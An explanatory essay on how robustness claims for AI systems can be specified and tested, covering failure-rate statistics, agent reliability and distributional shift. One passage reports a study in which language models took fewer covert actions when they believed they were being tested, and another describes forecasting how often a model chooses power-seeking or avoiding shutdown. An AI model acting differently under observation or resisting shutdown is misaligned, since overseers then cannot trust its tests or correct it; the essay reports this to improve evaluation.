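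Even when the conditions are well described, a tester can end up with easy cases. For example, 5,000 foggy pictures may show only 40 different signs, all on one new motorway. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to check whether the data include the cases that the claim covers, and whether there are enough of each to judge. They also ask for separate results for relevant groups, because a good average can hide poor results for one group, such as old signs with faded paint.

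The choice of metric can change the result. A car that detects a sign in one frame out of 20 scores 5% if the tester counts frames, but 100% if the tester counts signs and the car's memory retains that one detection.

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* raises a more basic objection, that measuring robustness by accuracy and similar scores lacks a theoretical justification. It proposes a measure derived from a theory of model validation instead. Accuracy can hide instability. If fog makes the recogniser misread 50 signs it had read correctly, but it happens to get 50 others right that it had misread, its accuracy stays the same. Counting missed signs is still useful, because people can relate them to danger on the road more easily than they can an abstract measure of stability.

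How strict the acceptance criterion should be depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a model that supports clinical decisions less deviation than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The test should also state a confidence level, because otherwise a car maker could base a claim on a single afternoon's drive. Missing 1 sign in 100 gives the same failure rate as missing 100 in 10,000, but the first result could easily be luck. Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness leaves out confidence, as does the definition of a robustness claim in Owotogbe and colleagues, though Owotogbe and colleagues ask for sufficient data in a separate requirement.

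A test has to specify the tester's level of access to the system. With "black-box" access, a tester can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. "White-box" access adds the model's parameters and intermediate calculations, and "outside-the-box" access can add code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. If a report doesn't state the access, "no successful attack found" could mean that specialists with the full model failed for a month, or that someone without access to the model's internals tried a few stickers on a parked car. Access also affects tests for ordinary error, because a tester who can't see the training data can't rule out that the recogniser learned from the same signs used in the test.

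Results also go out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing a system after important changes, such as model updates, retraining, deployment in a new setting or the discovery of new attack methods. One of the practitioners they surveyed warned against reassessing after every minor change, so a claim should list the changes that would require reassessment.

Putting a system into use can itself be such a change. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that estimated loan applicants' risk of defaulting. It was fair at first, but after a few months better-off groups had learned to game it, and the model put marginalised groups at a disadvantage. The earlier result no longer held, even though the software had not changed.

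### A list that practitioners endorse

Owotogbe and colleagues studied what a robustness audit should include. In their terms, testers observe how a system behaves, while auditors judge whether all the evidence, including test results, logs and documents, supports a stated claim. The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and condensed them into 43 requirements. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated every requirement on a five-point scale. They agreed or strongly agreed in 81.20% of the 5,504 ratings. Agreement was lowest, at 71.88%, for the requirement about involving people according to their exposure to failures.

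Two of the practitioners also pointed out that the list neglected components from other companies, so the researchers added a 44th requirement after the survey. It therefore has no rating. Auditors should identify the outside models, data, software and services that a system depends on, assess how a failure or change in them could affect it, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. This would matter to a car maker that buys its recogniser, because the supplier might update the model without announcing it.

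The survey measures what practitioners endorse. As Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that audits built this way find more failures. Respondents could agree without having to do anything, and it is hard to see why anyone would oppose checking the quality of test data, which 87.50% supported.

The sample isn't very reassuring either. Only 8.31% of the people invited responded, 40% of the final sample had less than a year's experience assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were between 18 and 24 years old. The literature search may have missed technical work because it required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey".

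Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors examine the same system, some with the list and some without, and comparing their conclusions. A more direct experiment would be to plant known faults in a system and count how many each group finds. Until someone does this, the list is best used as a reminder of what auditors might forget.

### Three claims for one recogniser

Each of the middle columns below is a complete claim about the same road-sign recogniser. The product details and all figures are invented.

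| Part | Ordinary error | Distributional shift | Attack | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | Software 4.2 with its standard camera, memory and factory settings, in the finished car | As for ordinary error | As for ordinary error | No |
| Behaviour | The display shows the correct speed limit when the car reaches the sign; a blank counts as a failure | As for ordinary error | As for ordinary error | No |
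| Conditions | Daylight, no fog, undamaged signs, German public roads | The same roads in fog, with visibility of 50 to 200 metres; the training data contain almost no fog | Daylight, no fog; an attacker with a car of the same model puts stickers on up to 10% of a sign's surface | Yes |
| Choice of cases | Random draw from the road authority's register of signs | Random draw from the same register, on days with such fog | Search for the best sticker design for 20 working days, then a trial on randomly drawn copies of signs | Yes, above all for attack |
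| Metric | Share of signs with a failure | As for ordinary error | Share of stickered signs with a failure, one pass per sign | Only in what the tester counts |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 1% | At most 3% | At most 10% | It may |
| Level of confidence | 95%, for signs in the register | 95%, for fog like that on the test days | 95%, for the best design found; none for other designs | Yes, in what it covers |
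| Tester's access | The car and the locations of all signs in the training data | As for ordinary error | Also the model's parameters and unlimited trials | Yes, for attack |
| What ends validity | New software, camera, settings or sign design | As for ordinary error | Also a newly published attack that fits the conditions | One addition for attack |

Tests for intentional and unintentional failures are comparable only if they cover the same system and the same behaviour. If a car maker tested the finished car for ordinary error but only the bare model for attack, the car's memory alone could account for much of the difference in results. The conditions have to change between tests because they determine which cause of failure is being tested.

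To test the attack claim, the team first searches for a sticker design, then measures how well it works on a random draw of signs that weren't used to develop it. The 95% therefore covers only the second step. With another week, the team might have found better stickers, and more passes with the old ones wouldn't reveal this.

The method allows all three failure limits to be the same. Someone who considers a missed speed limit equally dangerous whatever the cause could require 1% in all three columns, though then no car might pass the third test. Choosing 10% for the third test means accepting more failures under attack, perhaps because few people will put stickers on signs.

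The claims don't cover every way the recogniser can fail. None of them deals with the recogniser detecting a sign that isn't there. A claim about that would need a different behaviour and a different metric, such as the number of false detections per 1,000 kilometres.

### Whether a standard can contain so much detail

One could object that nobody can reuse a document this specific. A standard that named software version 4.2 and German roads would apply to only one car, and the next update would make it obsolete. Committees take years to agree on a text, so they can hardly write one for every product.

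But only the claim has to be this specific. Tamponi and colleagues propose arranging the standards in layers. General standards would set out principles and terms for all AI systems, and domain-specific standards would identify each domain's risks and map the possible disturbances. A repository run by the European standards organisations would collect test methods and benchmarks, so that recommendations could change faster than the standards. Developers could add methods and experiences, but these would only be informative until the organisations updated the official recommendations.

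The table for the recogniser can be divided this way. A general standard could define the terms, require all nine parts, and make developers set the criterion before the test. A standard for road-sign recognition could define a missed sign, specify the fog and the permitted stickers, and require counting by sign instead of by frame. The car maker would then only have to add the product's details and the results. Another manufacturer could use both standards unchanged, which largely answers the objection.

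Tamponi and colleagues call for an exhaustive list of disturbances in every domain but concede that identifying all possible risks is unrealistic. A complete list of attacks is impossible because attackers keep inventing new ones. Their medical comparison also suggests that a domain can be too broad a unit. Both classifiers detect disease in images with similar neural networks, yet the researchers tested them in very different ways. A standard for medical imaging would therefore still leave developers a lot of choice. It would have to set requirements for particular tasks or require written reasons for every omission.

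Tamponi and colleagues say that domain standards won't fragment as long as they build on the general ones. That is plausible for terminology but less certain for test methods, because two committees can start from the same principles and still define "heavy fog" differently. A delivery robot and a car might then both pass a fog test even though only one was tested in visibility below 100 metres. If every claim had to state the visibility tested, readers could at least notice the difference.

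Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies to agree on what a developer must do to support a claim, rather than mandate a single test, metric or threshold. Several of the practitioners they surveyed also wanted to keep some flexibility, and one warned against overburdening low-risk systems. This advice suits a general standard, since no single failure rate makes sense for both reading speed limits and filtering spam. Within one domain, however, it can prevent comparison. If every car maker justifies its own fog conditions, way of counting failures and limit, each claim may be testable, but buyers can't compare two cars. The domain standard should therefore fix at least the conditions and the metric, even where the committee can't agree on a limit.

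## Ordinary error: estimating a failure rate and deciding how low is enough

The invented claim about ordinary error was that the road-sign recogniser misses at most 1% of signs in clear daylight, with 95% confidence. The car maker can use statistics to calculate how many signs the car has to drive past in testing, but has to justify the 1% limit on other grounds.

### The rate and the estimate

Suppose the road authority's register lists every speed-limit sign in the country. The expected failure rate is the chance that the recogniser fails on a sign drawn at random from that register. In symbols,

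*p* = Σ *w*(*x*) · *f*(*x*),

where *x* runs over all inputs in the population, *w*(*x*) is the chance of drawing *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails on it. For a program that always gives the same answer to the same picture, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so its *f*(*x*) can lie anywhere in between.

The weights *w*(*x*) are easy to overlook. If every sign in the register is equally likely to be selected, the result is a failure rate per sign. But drivers pass a motorway sign far more often than one in a village lane, so the failure rate per sign passed may be quite different. A standard has to specify which rate it limits.

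If the tester draws *n* signs independently and the recogniser fails on *k* of them, *k*/*n* estimates *p* without bias, and its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 10 failures in 1,000 signs, the estimate is 1%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many signs. The size of the register hardly affects the precision as long as it is much larger than the sample.

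Ten failures in 1,000 therefore don't support the car maker's claim. The estimate is exactly 1%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The test rules out a true rate above 1% with 95% confidence only if the recogniser misses at most 4 of the 1,000 signs.

### A run without failures

The shortest test allows no failures at all. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the rate at which such a run would have a chance of only 5%:

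(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The run would be even less likely at any higher rate, so the tester can exclude those rates with 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/*n* once *n* exceeds a few dozen. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the limit of 1%, the car has to read 299 signs without a miss. For a limit of one in 10,000, it has to read 29,956, and each further tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many signs.

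The 95% confidence level means that a recogniser that misses at least 1% of signs passes the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a recogniser that passed has a 95% chance of missing fewer than 1%, because that chance also depends on how many recognisers are that good in the first place.

Good systems often fail short tests. A recogniser that misses only 0.5% of signs, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing a test that requires it to read 299 signs without a miss. It has a 44% chance of passing a test with 1,000 signs and at most 4 failures. With 10,000 signs, the tester could allow just over 80 failures, and this recogniser would almost certainly pass, with about 50. A car maker confident in its recogniser therefore has a reason to pay for a longer test.

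The tester also has to fix the number of signs in advance. If the tester restarts the count after every failure without changing the software, a recogniser that misses 1% of signs will eventually pass 299 in a row, after about 1,900 signs on average.

### Cases that resemble one another

These calculations assume independent cases. A camera takes many pictures of each sign, and if faded paint defeats the recogniser in one picture, it will probably do so in the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with a factor called the design effect,

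1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between failures within a group. If ρ is 0, the pictures of one sign are no more alike than pictures of different signs. If ρ is 1, they all pass or fail together. Dividing the number of cases by the factor gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the car maker has 30,000 pictures without a failure, but they show only 300 signs, with 100 pictures of each. With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 50.5 and the effective sample is about 594. The 3/*n* bound is then roughly 0.5%, compared with 0.01% for 30,000 independent pictures.

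A run without failures gives no information about ρ, since there are no failures to cluster. The tester has to either take ρ from earlier tests or assume the worst case and count signs instead of pictures. Counting signs in this example leaves 300 cases and a bound of 1%.

### Rates too low for testing

Many developers could run 30,000 tests, but aircraft designers work with much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. This is less strict than it looks, because they calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure.

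In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. If the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, one copy of the system would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

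Developers cannot avoid long testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement, because rare faults appear last and take up most of the testing time. One program in the data that Butler and Finelli used failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

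Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can run quickly in tests. If a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 1.3 years. Many machine-learning systems could benefit. The X-ray program, for example, can work through stored images far faster than patients arrive. However, as Butler and Finelli point out, someone also has to check every answer. A test on 30,000 X-rays needs 30,000 reliable diagnoses, which will probably take much longer than the computing.

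Littlewood and Strigini ask what a person may reasonably believe after a run without failures. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system, they derive that the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ failure-free hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. To expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, someone must have more or less expected that many before the test.

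Such a belief would need other evidence, such as the record of the development method. If a method has worked for each of ten earlier products, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 chance that it will work for the next. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining test results with such evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

Road deaths are also rare per mile driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show how safe they are compared with human drivers. For every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes.

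| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The cars are better than human drivers, if their rate is 20% lower (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

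A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. The 275 million figure also comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Crashes are frequent enough to measure in a test, but a low crash rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the cars' crashes are about as severe as those of human drivers.

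Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagrees and finds that a few million miles are typically enough to validate fatal-crash safety, though his figure for Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, is 1.9 billion miles. By the 3/*n* rule, 10 million miles without a death rule out only rates above 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the American average. An estimate in the low millions must therefore depend on assumptions as well as mileage, and a regulator would have to examine those assumptions.

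### Language models and agents

For a language model, the population is less obvious. Developers usually report the share of correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only those questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that universe, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer nearly always wants to know the generalized accuracy, since customers won't ask the benchmark's questions.

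NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, and demonstrated it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates are more precise but depend on additional assumptions. The model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. For example, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The language models answered each table problem more consistently than each logic question, and the table problems differed more from one another. Repeated answers to one table problem therefore form a group with a higher ρ, and a tester learns more from new problems than from repetition.

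Inconsistency can matter to users even when the average is good. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. The other simulates airline customer service, and they used 26 of its tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. Among their twelve metrics is outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of

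(2*p̂* − 1)²,

where *p̂* is the share of successful attempts at a task. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never the other 20% scores 1. An agent that solves every task four times out of five has the same accuracy and scores 0.36. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do. The second may fail on any of them, and has only a 33% chance of getting the same task right five times in a row.

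Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or outperformed larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. The improvement in reliability was moderate on the airline tasks, and there was hardly any on the others. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of agents' work and that they tried only one set of surrounding software for each.

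The study's sample is also small by the standards of this section. An agent that solved all 26 airline tasks on every attempt could still fail on up to 11% of similar tasks, because five attempts at each task don't make 130 independent cases. The study is good evidence that accuracy and consistency are different, but its sample is too small to certify an agent for a job where one failure in 100 is too many.

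Some failures are so rare that no affordable benchmark contains any. Test sets typically have hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge the gap by recording more than pass or fail. For each test query they measure the probability that the model responds in the unwanted way, even if that probability is tiny. They convert each probability *q* into a score,

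ψ = −ln(−ln *q*),

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst query in a much larger set. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. The line then predicts 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

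One experiment used 100,000 generated sets of instructions that cast a model as, say, a health or sales assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. The advantage was smaller when no instructions in the test set had pushed the probability above one half, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. Those are the cases in which a developer most needs a forecast.

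Another experiment used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That makes it useful as a warning but too imprecise for a pass mark.

Littlewood and Strigini's argument still applies to this method. It needs fewer tests because it makes the strong assumption that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this only for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, because simulating larger ones would have taken too much computation.

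Even a very low failure rate can make a failure likely over enough queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. An acceptance criterion for rare and serious failures should therefore state the expected number of uses along with the failure rate per query.

Official guidance on evaluation has so far focused on procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows it still has to decide what counts as a pass.

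### When the numbers don't carry over

An estimated failure rate applies to a system in use only if the test cases are representative of that use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, and Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and real queries come from the same source. A test can become unrepresentative because the population changes afterward, which is distributional shift, or it can be unrepresentative from the start. Most benchmarks phrase each task in one way, but Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning affected many models' success rates. Customers will word their requests in thousands of ways, so a tester should sample those wordings too.

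The labels must also be correct. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Measured accuracy rose when they dropped the faulty tasks. Even a few wrong labels can badly distort the estimate of a low failure rate. If the X-ray program is wrong once in 1,000 images and the doctors' labels are wrong once in 100, the test will show a failure rate of about 1.1%, nearly all of it due to the labels. A tester can have experts re-examine every apparent failure, but this will miss cases where the program and the label share a mistake.

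A model may have seen the test questions during training, in which case its score partly measures memory. Widely used benchmarks are harder to keep out of training data. An agent may also look up the answers online. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, which developers can't see. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for wrong labels or odd phrasing.

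Finally, the system has to behave in use as it did in the test. The Hugging Face incident raised doubts about this for models that reason about how they are graded. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from a user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't.

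The 0.4% is therefore hard to interpret. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may come from models that behave differently when they detect a test. A larger sample would only estimate the same test-time rate more precisely. Testers can make the cases more realistic by taking them from records of actual use, and operators can compare the measured rate with what they see after release. Neither method works well for failures that are both rare and hard to spot.

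### Where the limit comes from

When a machine takes over a person's job, human performance is the obvious benchmark. Society already lives with that level of risk, so any improvement is a gain. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that because surgeons fail fairly often, even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients.

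No single number describes human performance. Kalra and Paddock report that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that many injuries and crashes are missing from the statistics. The average also includes the worst drivers. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, so a car that only matches the average may well be more dangerous than a sober driver. A standard that refers to human performance should specify the group of people, the year and the conditions.

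If the new system replaces an older machine or procedure, the tester can run both on the same cases. This makes the comparison fairer and often reduces the number of cases needed, because the cases on which both succeed or both fail cancel out. A hospital could require that new X-ray software miss no more cases than the old. But the old software may never have been good enough, and a series of replacements that are each allowed to be slightly worse can end up much worse than the original. The hospital may also use the new software differently, for instance on patients whom a doctor used to examine first. Many language-model agents have no earlier system to compare with.

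The remaining approach starts from the harm that people are willing to tolerate and works backwards. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers derive the requirement for a computer from an analysis of the plant or aircraft around it. Suppose the hospital decides to accept at most one death in ten years from pneumonia that the program missed. It treats 2,000 patients with pneumonia a year, a doctor catches 90% of the program's misses, and 5% of the uncaught ones are fatal (all figures are invented). With a miss rate *p*, the expected deaths per year are

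2,000 × *p* × 0.10 × 0.05 = 10*p*.

Suppose doctors review a program's results, and the program and doctors together may miss at most 0.1% of cases. If the doctors catch 90% of the program's misses, the program may miss at most 1% of cases. If they come to trust the program and catch only half of its misses, the limit drops to 0.2%. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

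Such a calculation shows where the limit comes from, and critics can dispute each number in it. But several of the numbers will be guesses, and somebody has to state how many deaths are acceptable, which hospitals and regulators may be reluctant to do in writing. The resulting limit may also be impossible to verify by testing, as it is for aircraft.

Tolerable harm is the best basis for a limit where people can estimate the consequences of a failure, because matching the human rate or the old system's rate only preserves an existing level of risk. Either rate can serve as a minimum requirement alongside that limit. British safety practice also expects developers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", even when they are already tolerable.

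In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measured reliability is important for showing that a developer has done this. He doubts that standards will require it, since it isn't practical for every system, and warns that developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk. A standard could avoid this by requiring a measured failure rate wherever testing can show that the limit is met, and a written explanation of the other evidence where it can't. The hospital's stricter limit of 0.2% can be tested, because that takes about 1,500 pneumonia cases without a miss, fewer than the hospital sees in a year.

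## Distributional shift: testing for conditions that differ from the data

A hospital that tests its X-ray program on 1,500 pneumonia cases learns how well the program works on patients like its own. If a clinic with an older scanner borrows the program, the result may no longer apply because of distributional shift. Someone therefore has to decide which other scanners, patients and places to test, and that decision often determines whether the system passes.

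### Which part of the data changes

Every input *x*, such as a picture, has a correct answer *y*, called its label. The joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) · *P*(*x* | *y*).

Here *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the label given the input, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is the probability of the input given the label. Types of shift differ in which factor changes.

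Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), but not the distribution of labels for a given input, *P*(*y* | *x*). For example, a driver might use a road-sign recogniser on a winter evening when it was trained on daytime pictures. The pictures are darker, but the correct label for a 50 sign is still 50.

Label shift changes *P*(*y*) but not *P*(*x* | *y*). In the earlier example, 10% of patients had pneumonia, and the X-ray program missed 10% of the sick and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy. Suppose a screening clinic uses the program where only 1% of patients are sick, and sick lungs look the same as before. Among 10,000 patients, the program flags 90 of the 100 sick and 495 of the 9,900 healthy. Only 15% of the flagged patients have pneumonia, compared with 67% at the hospital. Accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5% to 94.95%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would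 miss this drop.

Concept shift changes *P*(*y* | *x*), so the same input has a different correct answer. A British 50 sign looks much like a German one but means 50 miles per hour, or about 80 kilometres per hour. A German car that reads the number correctly but displays 50 km/h in Britain is showing the wrong limit.

Distinguishing the types is useful because each requires different evidence. For label shift, the tester can often recalculate old results with new proportions, as above. Covariate shift requires new inputs, and concept shift requires new labels, since the inputs may look unchanged.

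Real shifts are seldom of only one type. The clinic's scanner changes the images, its younger patients change how common pneumonia is, and its doctors may diagnose by different rules. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) objects to methods that assume only one type can occur. He argues that such assumptions are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what causes a shift. A standard should therefore have developers describe the clinic rather than name the type of shift.

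### Where the operating conditions end

Operating conditions are the stated range of users, inputs and surroundings in which the system is meant to work. A failure counts as a defect only if it happens within that range. For example, a sign misread at night is a defect if the car maker's claim covers night driving, but it is left out of the score if the claim covers only daylight, because the driver has then used the recogniser outside its intended range.

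The developer usually defines the conditions a system is meant to operate in, and can turn a failed test into a pass by narrowing them without changing the software. A car maker whose recogniser does badly at night can write "daylight only" in the manual. Drivers will still see the display at night, and many won't have read the manual. The program for diabetic eye disease that struggled with badly lit images in Thai clinics would look much better if its stated operating conditions excluded bad lighting.

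Some boundaries make a claim impossible to disprove. If the recogniser is meant only for "images similar to the training data", the developer can answer every failure by saying the image must have been different.

A standard can make it harder for developers to claim that a system works only in a narrow range of conditions. It can require them to estimate how much of the expected use falls inside that range, so that buyers see that "daylight only" excludes, say, a quarter of their driving. It can also require conditions that someone can check while the system is in use. A car can measure darkness, but neither the car nor the driver can tell whether a sign's lettering was rare in the training data. Both rules make a narrow claim visible but don't prevent it. Prevention would require a minimum range of conditions, which for road-sign recognition would surely include night, since people drive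 at night.

### One recogniser, two verdicts

Even with night included, the result depends on how much of it there is in the test. Suppose a recogniser reads 95% of signs correctly by day and 70% at night. If a share *n* of the test cases are at night, its score is

(1 − *n*) × 95% + *n* × 70%.

A competing recogniser gets 88% right at any time of day (all these figures are invented).

| Share of cases at night | First recogniser | Its worst group | Competitor |
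|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 70% | 88% |
| 20% | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 70% | 88% |

With a pass mark of 90%, the first recogniser passes if a tenth of the test cases are at night but fails if half are, even though the software is the same. The competitor fails whatever the proportion, although it is better for anyone who does more than 28% of their driving at night. If a standard sets a pass mark but not the mix of day and night cases, whoever collects the test data determines the result.

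Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying shift, describe test data in the same way, as a mixture of domains such as hospitals or cameras:

*P*ₜₑₛₜ = Σ *q*(*d*) · *P*(*d*).

Each domain *d* has its own fixed distribution *P*(*d*), and *q*(*d*) is its share of the test. In subpopulation shift, all the test domains occur in the training data, but in different proportions. In domain generalization, the test domains are new. More night driving than in the training data is an example of subpopulation shift. If a test report gives separate error rates for day and night, buyers can calculate the score for their own mix of day and night driving, but they can't do this for a country where nobody has tested the car.

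### The worst case over a set of distributions

A standard can avoid choosing one mixture by limiting the failure rate under the least favourable one. In symbols, the worst-case failure rate of a system *f* is

*R*(*f*) = max over *Q* in 𝒬 of *P*( *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* ), with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *Q*,

where 𝒬 is the set of distributions that the claim covers. If 𝒬 contains every mixture of day and night, the worst one is all night, and the first recogniser's worst-case failure rate is 30%. If 𝒬 contains only mixtures with at most half the cases at night, the rate is 17.5%.

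Using the worst-group score replaces the choice of a mixture with the choice of a set of groups, and the score depends on how finely that set divides the cases. Suppose the recogniser's worst group is night cases, where it gets 70% right. If half of those cases are on lit streets, where it gets 85% right, and half are on unlit roads, where it gets 55% right, separating them lowers its worst-group score to 55%. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer few, large groups. The people who write the standard for a domain are better placed to choose the set, with advice from users and those the system may harm, and they should publish it before anyone runs the test.

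Sampling whole domains at random leaves testers less room to choose the conditions. Robey proposes selecting 100 American hospitals at random, training a system on their data and then using it in all hospitals. His method minimises a quantile of the error across domains, such as the level that the error stays below in 90% of them. The same sampling would also suit a test. If a finished system met its limit at each of 100 randomly chosen hospitals, the rule of three would put the share of hospitals where it fails below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Robey concedes that hospitals are rarely independent, because they share funders and service providers, and that new hospitals could undermine the result.

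One of his experiments shows that two methods with nearly the same average error can differ widely in their worst-group error. The task was to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests, and each domain was a family of similar molecules. The average error was 0.051 with standard training and 0.053 with his method, on the scale used in training. In the worst family, the error was 16.04 with standard training and 7.16 with his method. However, the 43,793 test families averaged only 3.6 molecules each, so one odd molecule could determine the worst result. A standard that limits worst-group error therefore also needs a minimum group size.

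### How researchers have measured shift

The best-known measurements come from image classifiers that are long out of date, but they reveal test-design problems that anyone writing a standard still has to solve. Many of the measurements use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created a test called ImageNet-C by using software to damage ImageNet photographs. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they added up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and expressed the total as a percentage of AlexNet's total. ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet, averaged 76.7%.

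Much of this improvement came from ResNet-50's better accuracy on undamaged photographs, where it was wrong 23.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted these error rates to compare only the increase caused by corruption. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105, meaning that corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's, though ResNet-50 still made fewer mistakes in total.

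Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 image corruptions in their ImageNet-C benchmark, because a model trained on them looks more robust than it is. That works as an agreement among researchers, but a company that needs a certificate has a strong incentive to train on any published list of corruptions. Simulated fog may also differ from real fog, and Koh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which robustness to synthetic changes didn't carry over to natural ones.

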